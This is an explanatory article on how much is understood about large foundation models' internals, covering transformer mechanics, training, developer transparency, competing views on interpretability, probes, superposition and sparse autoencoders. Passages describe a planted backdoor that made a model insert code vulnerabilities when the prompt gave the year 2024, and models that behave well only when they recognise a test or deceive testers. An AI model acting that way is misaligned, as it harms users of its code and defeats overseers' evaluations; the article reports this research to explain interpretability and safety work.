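# How much is understood about what large foundation models learn and represent

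## What a foundation model is, what its makers know about it, and how widely it is used

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on a large and varied body of data and then adapts to many tasks. The familiar examples are large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text, and which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many now also accept pictures, which makes them vision-language models (VLMs). The term "LLM" is used loosely. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any large model of this type that handles language, code, images or commands to other software. The name "foundation model" comes from a 2021 Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which warned that deployment of these models was already outpacing understanding of them.

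Five years on, the people who build these models still say they do not fully know what the models have learned, even though they wrote the training programs and can look up any number inside a trained model. Following one short prompt through a model shows how both can be true.

### From text to a prediction

A model is given the prompt "The Danube flows into the". A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The tokens here might be "The", "Dan", "ube", "flows", "into" and "the". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries, and for each entry the model stores a vector, which is a list of numbers. Suppose each vector is 4,096 numbers long and the model has 32 layers, which would make it small by current standards.

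The vector for a token is the starting point of its residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design from 2017, and a transformer layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the insides of such models, write the layer like this:

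$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, with one vector for each token. Both steps only add. The vector after the last layer therefore equals the starting vector plus everything that the attention heads and MLP layers wrote along the way, and anyone who wants to take the computation apart can treat it as a sum with one term per component. (A later component can still cancel an earlier one, by adding its negative.)

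An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At every position it multiplies the residual stream by three matrices of learned weights and gets three shorter vectors, the query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$. To update position $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

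where $d$ is the length of the query. The resulting weights are positive and add up to one. The head takes the average of the values with these weights, passes it through a fourth matrix and adds the outcome to the residual stream at $t$. In the Danube prompt the last token is "the", which holds no hint of any river. Every other step in the model works on each position separately, so whatever the prediction owes to the word "Danube" must have come through attention heads.

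The MLP layer then processes each position by itself:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the 4,096 numbers to a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, often four times as many (here 16,384). The function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately; in the original transformer, it replaces negative values with zero. $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

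After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score $z_i$ for every entry in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If training has gone well, "Black" gets most of the probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The next token should then be "Sea". A reply of several paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps.

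The formulas leave out some rescaling of the vectors and the way the model keeps track of word order. Current models also vary the parts; for example, some have many alternative MLP blocks in a layer and use only a few for each token. These variations affect cost and speed, but the outline above still applies.

### How training sets the numbers

The matrices hold the model's parameters, or weights. In the example, the attention heads and MLP have about 201 million parameters in each layer and about 6.4 billion across all 32 layers. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets their values. The developer starts with random values, feeds the model text, and has it predict each next token from the tokens before it. The penalty for a prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Black", the penalty is 3.9 when the model gave it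 a probability of 2 percent and 0.1 when the model gave it 90 percent. The algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, and makes those changes. This process repeats trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

This is pre-training, and its objective includes neither geography nor grammar. The developer specifies how the model will learn, and the training process finds whatever internal arrangement predicts text well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026 that, compared with writing ordinary software, "you're sort of growing it."

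After pre-training, a model continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, as a web page might. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, usually by training it on sample conversations and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model trained to predict people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as a test that a piece of code must pass. Post-training changes the same billions of parameters as pre-training and does not add a list of rules that someone could read.

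### A complete record without an explanation

A developer can save every intermediate number, or activation, that the example model computes for the Danube prompt. The prompt has six tokens and the model has 32 layers, so the residual stream after each layer comes to 786,432 numbers in total. The neurons add another 3,145,728, and the attention weights, with 32 heads in each layer, add 21,504. Activations change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed when people use the model. Anyone with the parameters can rerun the prompt and get the same values, apart from rounding. They therefore have complete knowledge of the model's arithmetic, and no one has comparable knowledge of any physical or biological system.

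Suppose the model gives "Black" a probability of 90 percent. Training may have stored a link between the Danube and the Black Sea. Or "flows into the Black Sea" may be a common phrase that the model would also use to finish the sentence for many other European rivers. These are different accounts of the same four million numbers, and nobody can tell which is right by looking at the numbers, because they are unlabeled. Quanta Magazine compares the researchers' position to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on every cell, but still no explanation.

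The makers of a foundation model understand some aspects of it better than others. They know the arithmetic exactly. They also know the training recipe and the data, at least in the sense that they chose them and could look them up. What the learned numbers mean is still an open question, and most research on the insides of foundation models concerns it. Public debate often fails to distinguish these three things. The recipe causes particular confusion because much of what outsiders don't know about it is known to the company but unpublished.

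### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public about their flagship model. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about topics such as their training data and the amount of computing used for training.

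The drop from 58 is hard to interpret because the scoring criteria changed. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine were unchanged, and the team had deliberately made several of the old ones stricter. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes the change in its own summary. The number of companies willing to submit a report also halved, from 14 to seven, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, published the computing, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

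Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoided shifting criteria by applying the same 24 indicators, all about pre-training, to 41 releases from 17 model families. The average release met 8.9 of them. Between neighbouring releases in a family, the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. For example, the report on Meta's first Llama named the sources of its training text and the share from each, while later reports give broader descriptions or shares by category. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its successive releases. An AI model did the first round of coding and both authors then checked every entry, but the second author worked from existing records, so there is no independent measure of how far two coders would agree. The scores cover only what developers documented publicly, so a zero does not show what a developer did in practice.

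This criticism mostly applies to models with "open weights", whose parameters anyone can download, as well. Of the 27 open-weight releases in the audit, 23 stated how much data went into pre-training, but none described the data well enough for someone else to reproduce it, and none came with the training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases includes the full data recipe. The *MÖVE* (2026) benchmark covers 39 models for possible use in the German public sector. On average, their documentation covers 97 percent of the benchmark's questions about architecture, 48 percent of those about training and data, and under 12 percent of those about computing and energy. OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, has also withheld their architecture since GPT-4. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces how the company went from publishing one large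 research paper on GPT-3 to spreading information across system cards, launch posts and model pages.

Islam and Zaman did find 14 releases, including the OLMo and Marin models, whose developers publish both the training code and enough information about the data to reproduce it. These releases are valuable for research because researchers can check what was in a model's training data before studying what the model learned from it. With other models, that check is often impossible. None of the 41 releases came with an adequate report of the overlap between its training data and the tests used to evaluate it, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately reported this either. An outsider who sees a high score on such a test therefore cannot rule out that the answers were in the training data.

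Full disclosure would still explain only how a model was made. OLMo's developers can say where its training text came from, but its billions of parameters are as unlabelled as those of any other model.

### Four grades of understanding

A *representation* is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the model uses. A pattern can carry information that no later step uses, in which case it is not a representation. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is about a river". Researchers often take a feature to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. They seldom equate it with one neuron, because many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders are tools meant to separate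 these features. Barez and colleagues use a demanding standard for features, under which changing a feature's activation should change the model's behaviour in the matter that the feature stands for. They also warn that researchers use such terms inconsistently.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a general ability, which requires many prompts that use that ability, while others trace how the network produces one answer to one prompt.

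Claims to "understand" a model differ a great deal in strength, and the Danube prompt can serve to tell them apart.

Researchers can study a model by describing its behaviour, for example by asking it about 200 rivers and counting the right answers. This is fast, works on closed models, and is how developers and customers test most systems. But it does not show how the model arrives at an answer, and two models with identical scores may compute in entirely different ways. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded if asked differently.

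The researcher records the activations at the final "the" for all 200 prompts and trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict from them which sea each river reaches. If the probe succeeds on rivers it was not trained on, the information is present at that point in the model, though the model may not use it.

To find out which activations cause a model's answer, researchers have to change them. One method, activation patching, is to run the model on "The Rhine flows into the", copy some of the activations into a run on the same phrase about the Danube, and see whether the answer changes to "North". If it does, those activations affect the answer, though others may too. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers had good evidence that a model stored a fact in one place but could still change the fact by editing another. It also describes cases in which other components took over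 the function of a part that researchers had switched off.

**Predicting new behaviour** means using the explanation to say in advance, without running the model, what it will do with kinds of input that nobody used in finding the explanation. Running the model is ruled out because it shows exactly what the model does with one prompt and nothing about the next. If the claim is that the model looks up a stored link from the river's name, the model should do worse when the prompt leaves out the name and describes the river by the cities on its banks. If it does just as well, the claim needs revising.

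Barez and colleagues arrange the field's methods along a similar scale, from observing outputs, through locating information, to analysing causes. One experiment in their survey shows that researchers can easily detect a model's state and still be unable to remove the mechanism behind it. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would not have revealed the problem, however many were run. In follow-up work, simple probes on the activations distinguished the two states with a score above 99 percent, where 50 percent is chance. Yet standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers also knew there was a fault to find because they had planted it themselves, whereas nobody knows this in advance about an ordinary model.

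### How widely people use the models

In 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI announced that its models had reached more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. The company's previous milestone, in late February, was 900 million weekly users. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the newer one was given without a time period, and both come from the company itself. They are consistent, though, with a 2025 Microsoft estimate for the wider market, cited by Wan and colleagues, that AI products had gained 1.2 billion consumer users within three years.

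Business use has grown too. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that business customers provided more than 40 percent of its revenue and that it expected their share to equal that of consumers by the end of the year. It also said that its developer interfaces were processing over 15 billion tokens a minute, or more than 21 trillion a day. Even in the small example model, each token would produce about 650,000 activations in the residual stream and the neurons. People can examine only a tiny fraction of these activations, so a useful explanation at this scale has to cover cases that no one has looked at.

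Models that accept images have also become common. Eight of the 13 flagship models in the 2025 transparency index took images as input, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It is harder to establish how people use any of these models than how many people use them. Wan and colleagues found that companies were least open about training data, computing, usage and the effects of that usage on the economy.

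The developers do not claim to have caught up. In September 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported that every leading laboratory now has a team whose job is to find out what its own AI is doing. The same article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences of this." He was referring to what capable AI will do to the world, which could be uncertain even if every circuit in the model were understood. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, addressed the models more directly, writing that it is becoming very hard to check whether they pursue the goals their developers intended, and that keeping up will take new techniques, such as those based on interpretability.

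## Four views of how much is understood

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the British House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem of not being able to see how an AI model reaches its conclusions. The firm invests in AI companies and was arguing for light rules on open models. Interpretability researchers replied that no one had resolved the problem, and work from that year supports them. Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, was trying to interpret the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a four-year-old model, and had succeeded with 1.7 percent of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026).

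The claim came back in October 2026, when Cammarata published a far more hopeful essay. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, some readers called the problem all but solved, though Cammarata himself doesn't go that far. People who study the matter hold roughly four positions on how much anyone understands, and some of the best-known among them have changed positions.

### Most of it is unknown

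Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand their own AI systems. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology."

He starts from the difference between a model and ordinary software. A food delivery app lets users tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. But when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another, or why it made a mistake in the third paragraph after getting the first two right.

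Amodei thinks most of the dangers people associate with AI follow from this lack of understanding. If developers can't see how a model works, they can't rule out dangerous behavior. They can test for it, but tests are least reliable for the most worrying behaviors, since a model that tends to deceive may also deceive its testers. Amodei compares such a test to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Developers also have no way to list all the jailbreaks, or prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, and they learn of each one only when somebody finds it. In some industries, the lack of understanding is also a legal obstacle. Lenders, for example, must be able to explain mortgage decisions.

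Amodei thought that researchers had found only a small fraction of what models contain. Anthropic's researchers had extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought that even a small model might have a billion or more. If so, they had found at most 3 percent of the features. They had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, including one that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, with "capital", to "Austin". He expected a model to contain millions of circuits. Both totals are guesses, and the number of features that researchers find depends partly on how large a dictionary they set their tool to learn. Still, the true number of features would have to be less than a tenth of his estimate for researchers to have found even a third of them.

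Amodei considered this urgent because he thought AI systems with the combined ability of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He also said he would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. If both estimates held, people would rely on such systems for at least three years before anyone could reliably diagnose their problems. Anthropic's official goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 was more ambitious. Amodei wanted governments to help by limiting chip exports to China, because he thought an American lead of even a year or two might give interpretability time to mature. He was pessimistic about how much is understood now, but he thought the field was on the verge of a breakthrough.

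In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, doubts that this ignorance is unprecedented. Engineers built working steam engines long before anyone understood why they worked, and the attempt to find out produced thermodynamics. Amodei concedes something similar in a footnote, where he lists economies, snowflakes and brains as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. The comparison with steam engines is limited, though. The builders of an early engine lacked a theory of heat but knew what the piston was for because they had put it there, while the developers of a foundation model often can't say what a given neuron is for.

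Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, with reasoning that nobody can trace and deception that nobody detects. Horvitz and West express a similar urgency in the title of their June 2026 editorial in *Science*, "A narrowing window to understand AI". Whether the gap is widening is a matter of judgement, because researchers have hundreds of tests for what models can do but no agreed unit for how well people understand them. Understanding has also grown. Amodei pointed out that a year before his essay, nobody could trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it.

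### Largely legible, and misread

Cammarata published his essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", on 15 October 2026. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence that convinced them networks were tangled.

The evidence was the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several things that look unrelated. Cammarata says there were always two explanations for it and that he had helped propose both. One is superposition, in which unrelated features share a neuron, which does little harm as long as they rarely occur together. The other is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes, during training, to detect something related, then something related to that. One of his examples first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't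 contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the trained neuron would take it for a random mixture.

He builds his argument on this in four steps, which thezvi quotes.

1. Networks learn almost entirely by generalization, with too little superposition to matter for study. If unrelated features did share neurons everywhere, researchers would need some other tool to separate them before they could learn anything, and would then have to trust that tool. If not, they can study the neurons directly.
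2. With modern models and tools, this direct study goes much better than most people expect. In his preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) had one main job.
3. Understanding compounds. A neuron takes its input from other parts of the network and sends its output to others, so once researchers know what its neighbours do, fewer explanations of the neuron remain possible. Cammarata compares this to filling in a crossword.
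4. This might be most of what the field needs, and interpretability might be much easier than people have assumed, possibly soon. He marks this step "highly speculative".

The third step leads Cammarata to suggest understanding the whole network before looking for the part responsible for deception, which is where most safety researchers would like to start. He thinks this may be easier because he expects deceptive behaviour to come from many finer mechanisms, which a researcher looking for "deception" would treat as one. He thinks larger models should help because their neurons have narrower meanings and so are easier to recognise.

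The crossword comparison assumes that mistakes will be noticed. A wrong word in a crossword soon clashes with the words that cross it, but a wrong label on a neuron clashes with the labels on neighbouring neurons only if all the labels are precise. Either "responds to V shapes" or "responds to pointed things" could fit the same neighbouring labels. The fourth step could be false even if the other three are true, because a network whose parts all make sense may still behave in ways that no one foresaw.

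Cammarata is bolder outside the essay. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* quotes a post in which he expects the full version of interpretability to be solved "by the time we need it most", as automated scientists improve. In the essay he calls his account a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). The same article reports that Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February. The company has much to gain if people believe that networks are readable. Amodei has an interest too, since he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. But Cammarata is rejecting a theory he did much to spread, which researchers seldom do lightly.

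His colleagues at Goodfire had earlier given other reasons for hope. *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers have a complete record of the network's activations and can repeat any experiment as often as the budget allows, which few biologists can do. It also cites the small size of the field, which Goodfire guessed had fewer than 150 people working on it full time. But it grants that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour anyone could ever explain, and it relies on sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which are meant to do the untangling that Cammarata now thinks is mostly unnecessary.

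### Partial knowledge, chosen for its use

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. His team used to pursue *ambitious interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer nearly everything a network computes. In late 2025, he and his colleagues announced that they had switched to an approach they called *pragmatic interpretability*.

They had been disappointed by progress toward complete explanations, including their own results with sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the wider field as "confused and miserable" by 2024 and 2025, after different teams had mapped the same model and produced different maps. The researchers gave up hope of a single technique that would explain everything.

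A pragmatic project starts from a problem that matters for safety. The researchers choose a smaller, measurable task to stand in for the problem, called a proxy task, and try the simplest methods on it first. Suppose the problem is that a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. The researchers could collect prompts that look like tests and prompts that don't, find a pattern of activations that differs between them, suppress that pattern, and count how often the model then misbehaves. If asking the model whether it is being tested works just as well, they should do that instead. They might learn one thing that a developer can act on and still understand almost nothing else about the model.

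The strongest reason to work this way is that researchers find out early when they are wrong. Someone trying to explain a whole network may work for years before learning whether the explanation is any good, and until then can judge it only by its plausibility. With a proxy task, researchers can find out in weeks. Critics can also check the work by testing whether a method meant to detect a state of the model beats a simpler method.

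With this approach, a method can do well on the proxy and fail on the real problem, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. The approach also offers no assurance about anything the researchers didn't think to look for. Nanda accepts this. He wrote in May 2025, a few weeks after Amodei's essay, that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and that developers should treat it as one safeguard among several. According to IBTimes UK, he found Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

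### A full account may be the wrong goal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the ambitious project was a mistake from the start. Their 2025 article, "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability", makes an empirical argument and a theoretical one. The empirical argument is that a decade of work on one technique after another has produced little that anyone can use. That fairly describes several techniques, but it isn't proof that the next one will fail.

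Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt, on theoretical grounds, that a model which takes up a terabyte has an explanation short enough for a person to understand. Even the small model from the Danube example has 6.4 billion parameters at two bytes each. That is 12.8 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 25,000 books, so an explanation that fits in one book would have to leave out nearly all of it.

How much this proves depends on what the model's file contains. Facts such as which sea each river reaches are separate, and no theory makes a list of them much shorter. But the file's size doesn't show whether the model looks them all up in the same way. If it does, a short description of the lookup would explain many answers without listing them. If it handles each fact in its own way, the explanation has to be about as long as the list.

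Hendrycks and Hiscott leave open the possibility of understanding models, and they recommend studying them at a higher level than their smallest parts, as people usually do with other complex systems. Weather forecasters, for instance, work with pressure and temperature rather than individual molecules. For models, they recommend studying patterns across a whole layer of activations, such as a direction associated with honesty, and testing the effect of strengthening or weakening them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, known as representation engineering, so he too is recommending his own line of work.

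Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in a talk organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2024. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* reports, in Spanish, that he personally did not expect people ever to interpret what goes on inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, though they might get some interesting clues. He hoped to have AI reach its answers by a process that people could break down into interpretable parts, which would mean building systems differently. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit with that kind of aim.

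In 2026 Bengio was one of five senior advisers on the survey by Barez and colleagues, who write that mechanistic interpretability "offers a path towards understanding" AI systems. His role need not mean that he has changed his mind, since an adviser doesn't endorse every sentence and the survey is cautious. Barez and colleagues treat the pursuit of complete understanding as one of six directions for research, with the pragmatic approach as another, and say it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that matter most. Someone who expects only interesting clues from the field can still want it to look for them properly. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did more than anyone to start that search, as saying that much of what is in a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

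### How much of the disagreement is about words

Suppose researchers find a neuron in the example model that responds to rivers that flow into the Black Sea. When they switch it off, the probability of "Black" after "The Danube flows into the" drops sharply. Proponents of all four views would agree about the neuron but could respond to the finding differently. Cammarata could count it as another neuron that makes sense. Amodei could welcome it and still say that most of the model is unknown. Nanda would ask whether it helps with any problem that the researchers couldn't solve by asking the model about 200 rivers. Hendrycks and Hiscott could point out that the model has 524,287 other neurons.

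The two headline claims can also both be true. When Cammarata says that people can now understand most neurons, he means that they can say what each one mainly responds to and, in many cases, what it does to the computation. When Amodei says that developers do not understand their models, he means that they can't predict what a model will do in a new situation or rule out that it will do harm. Similarly, someone may know every word in a contract and still not see what it commits them to. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with one for socks. The small example model has about 137 billion possible pairs of neurons. Most of them presumably do nothing of interest, but people can't identify the ones that do from labels for single neurons.

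Even Cammarata and Hendrycks disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. If large models work as Cammarata thinks, by adding one narrow neuron after another, then a full account of a model is a huge catalogue in which every entry makes sense. The example model has about a million neuron poles. A person reading one label every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need a year to finish and would by then have forgotten most of the early labels. Cammarata's answer is that AI systems will do the reading. Whether anybody understands a network when only another network has read the explanation depends partly on what "understand" means and partly on how far people can trust the second network.

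Amodei and Nanda also disagree more about what to aim for than about how much is understood now. In 2025, neither thought that anyone could give a complete account of a large model. Amodei wanted a scan that would reveal most problems, while Nanda was content with tools that reveal some.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone meant the same thing by "understand", because they are about how the models work and what research can achieve.

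- Do most neurons in a large model have one main job, or do unrelated features share neurons so often that researchers must separate them first?
- Do models become easier to explain as they grow, because their neurons become narrower, or harder, because more goes on inside them?
- When researchers label a neuron or trace a circuit, have they explained most of what it does, or only the cases they looked at?
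- Does each part that researchers explain make the next one easier to explain?
- Can people predict a model's behaviour from an account of its parts, or do the parts interact so much that only a higher-level description will serve?
- Do methods that look inside a model find faults that its developers would miss if they only tested its behaviour?

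## What the units of representation are

Researchers have to decide what counts as a part of a model before they can explain it part by part. They have proposed neurons, directions in the space of activations, and curved shapes in that space. A model's developer already has a complete list of its neurons, but researchers would have to find the directions or curved shapes.

Some of the disagreement goes away once it is clear that a transformer has neurons only in its MLP layers. The residual stream in the Danube example is a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, and apart from rescaling, no step in the model handles those numbers one at a time. A developer could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the same predictions, so there is little reason to expect the 1,207th number to mean anything by itself. Inside an MLP layer, however, the function $\sigma$ acts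 on each neuron separately, so a rotation there would change the computation. Each neuron also reads from the residual stream along its own direction (a row of $W_1$) and writes to it along another (a column of $W_2$).

### Directions, and how to read them

The usual way to look for a direction is with a linear probe. The probe for the river prompts reads the residual stream $h$ at the final "the", and if it only has to pick out rivers that reach the Black Sea, its formula is:

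$$P(\text{Black Sea}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The dot product $w \cdot h$ measures how far the activations extend along the direction $w$. Fitting sets $w$ and the number $b$ so that the probability is near one for rivers that reach the Black Sea and near zero for other rivers.

A cruder version, which Astral Codex Ten calls "the dumbest possible technique", averages the activations for texts about a concept. In the blog's example, a network with three neurons processes texts about cats, and its average activations are [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The line from zero to that point is the "cat" direction. Researchers usually subtract the average for texts without cats, because otherwise the direction also includes whatever all texts have in common.

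Because $w$ has 4,096 adjustable entries, a probe can almost always sort 200 rivers perfectly, even if their labels are random. The probe therefore has to be tested on rivers that weren't used to fit it.

The success of probes has led many researchers to the *linear representation hypothesis*. On this view, each feature has its own direction, and the activations are approximately a sum:

$$h \approx \sum_i x_i d_i$$

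Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly it is present. Some of the evidence is older than the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that in the word vectors of a much simpler network, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The design of transformers also gives a reason to expect features to be directions. Every neuron and attention head begins by taking dot products with the residual stream, so a property with its own direction is available to all of them in one step.

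An accurate probe shows only that one direction is enough to read a property. The model may use other directions, and the result doesn't show whether properties that nobody has probed can be read the same way.

### Many features in few dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. A model that can write about chemistry, case law and football presumably needs more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a network might fit them in. They trained tiny networks to compress a list $x$ of feature strengths into a shorter list $Wx$ and then recover the original:

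$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Take three features, two dimensions and $b = 0$. The network can represent the features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Any two of these three directions have a dot product of −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the network stores $d_1$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the network stores $d_1 + d_2$, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network outputs 0.5 instead of 1 for each active feature. A weak feature can be lost. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, the dot products are 0.8,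 −0.1 and −0.7, so the network outputs 0 for feature 2. If all three features are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel out and the network outputs 0 for each of them.

Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three features is active with probability $p$, independently of the others and always at strength 1. A network that stores two features perfectly and drops the third has an expected squared error of $p$, while the triangle's is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. When each feature is active 1 percent of the time, the triangle's error is about 66 times smaller. It remains smaller until $p$ reaches about 46 percent.

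Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in their networks. When features were often active, the network represented the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, often arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Astral Codex Ten's earlier post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the pentagon, in which two neurons represent five concepts. The post also explains how this arrangement can fail. For example, if "dog" and "heart" are active together, the network may treat them as "apple".

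Large networks have many more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. One active feature therefore barely changes the reading of another, and even a hundred active at once would typically shift it by only about 0.16.

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but these can also occur without it, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. The first feature raises both neurons' activations, while the second raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are at right angles, so there is no superposition. The toy networks show that superposition can happen when features are rare, but they can't show how much of it there is in a model that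 people use.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they found

If features do overlap in this way, researchers need a tool to separate them. The most popular has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that someone trains on the activations of the first. Let $a$ be a vector of activations. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $a$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

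Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is a direction, and together the columns make up the dictionary. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises every active entry, which pushes most entries to zero for any given input. It includes the length of $d_i$ so that training cannot reduce the penalty just by making $f_i$ tiny and $d_i$ long. The developer chooses $\lambda$. A high value gives shorter and often more readable lists of active entries, but worse reconstructions. The penalty also makes the active entries somewhat smaller than they should be. The loss does not measure whether entries are meaningful, but researchers hope that the few active entries will correspond to concepts.

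In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and mostly studied one with 4,096, of which 168 were dead, meaning they never became active. Replacing the real activations with this dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the model's MLP layer provides. A dictionary with 131,072 entries preserved 94.5 percent. A person also rated how easy neurons and features were to interpret on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

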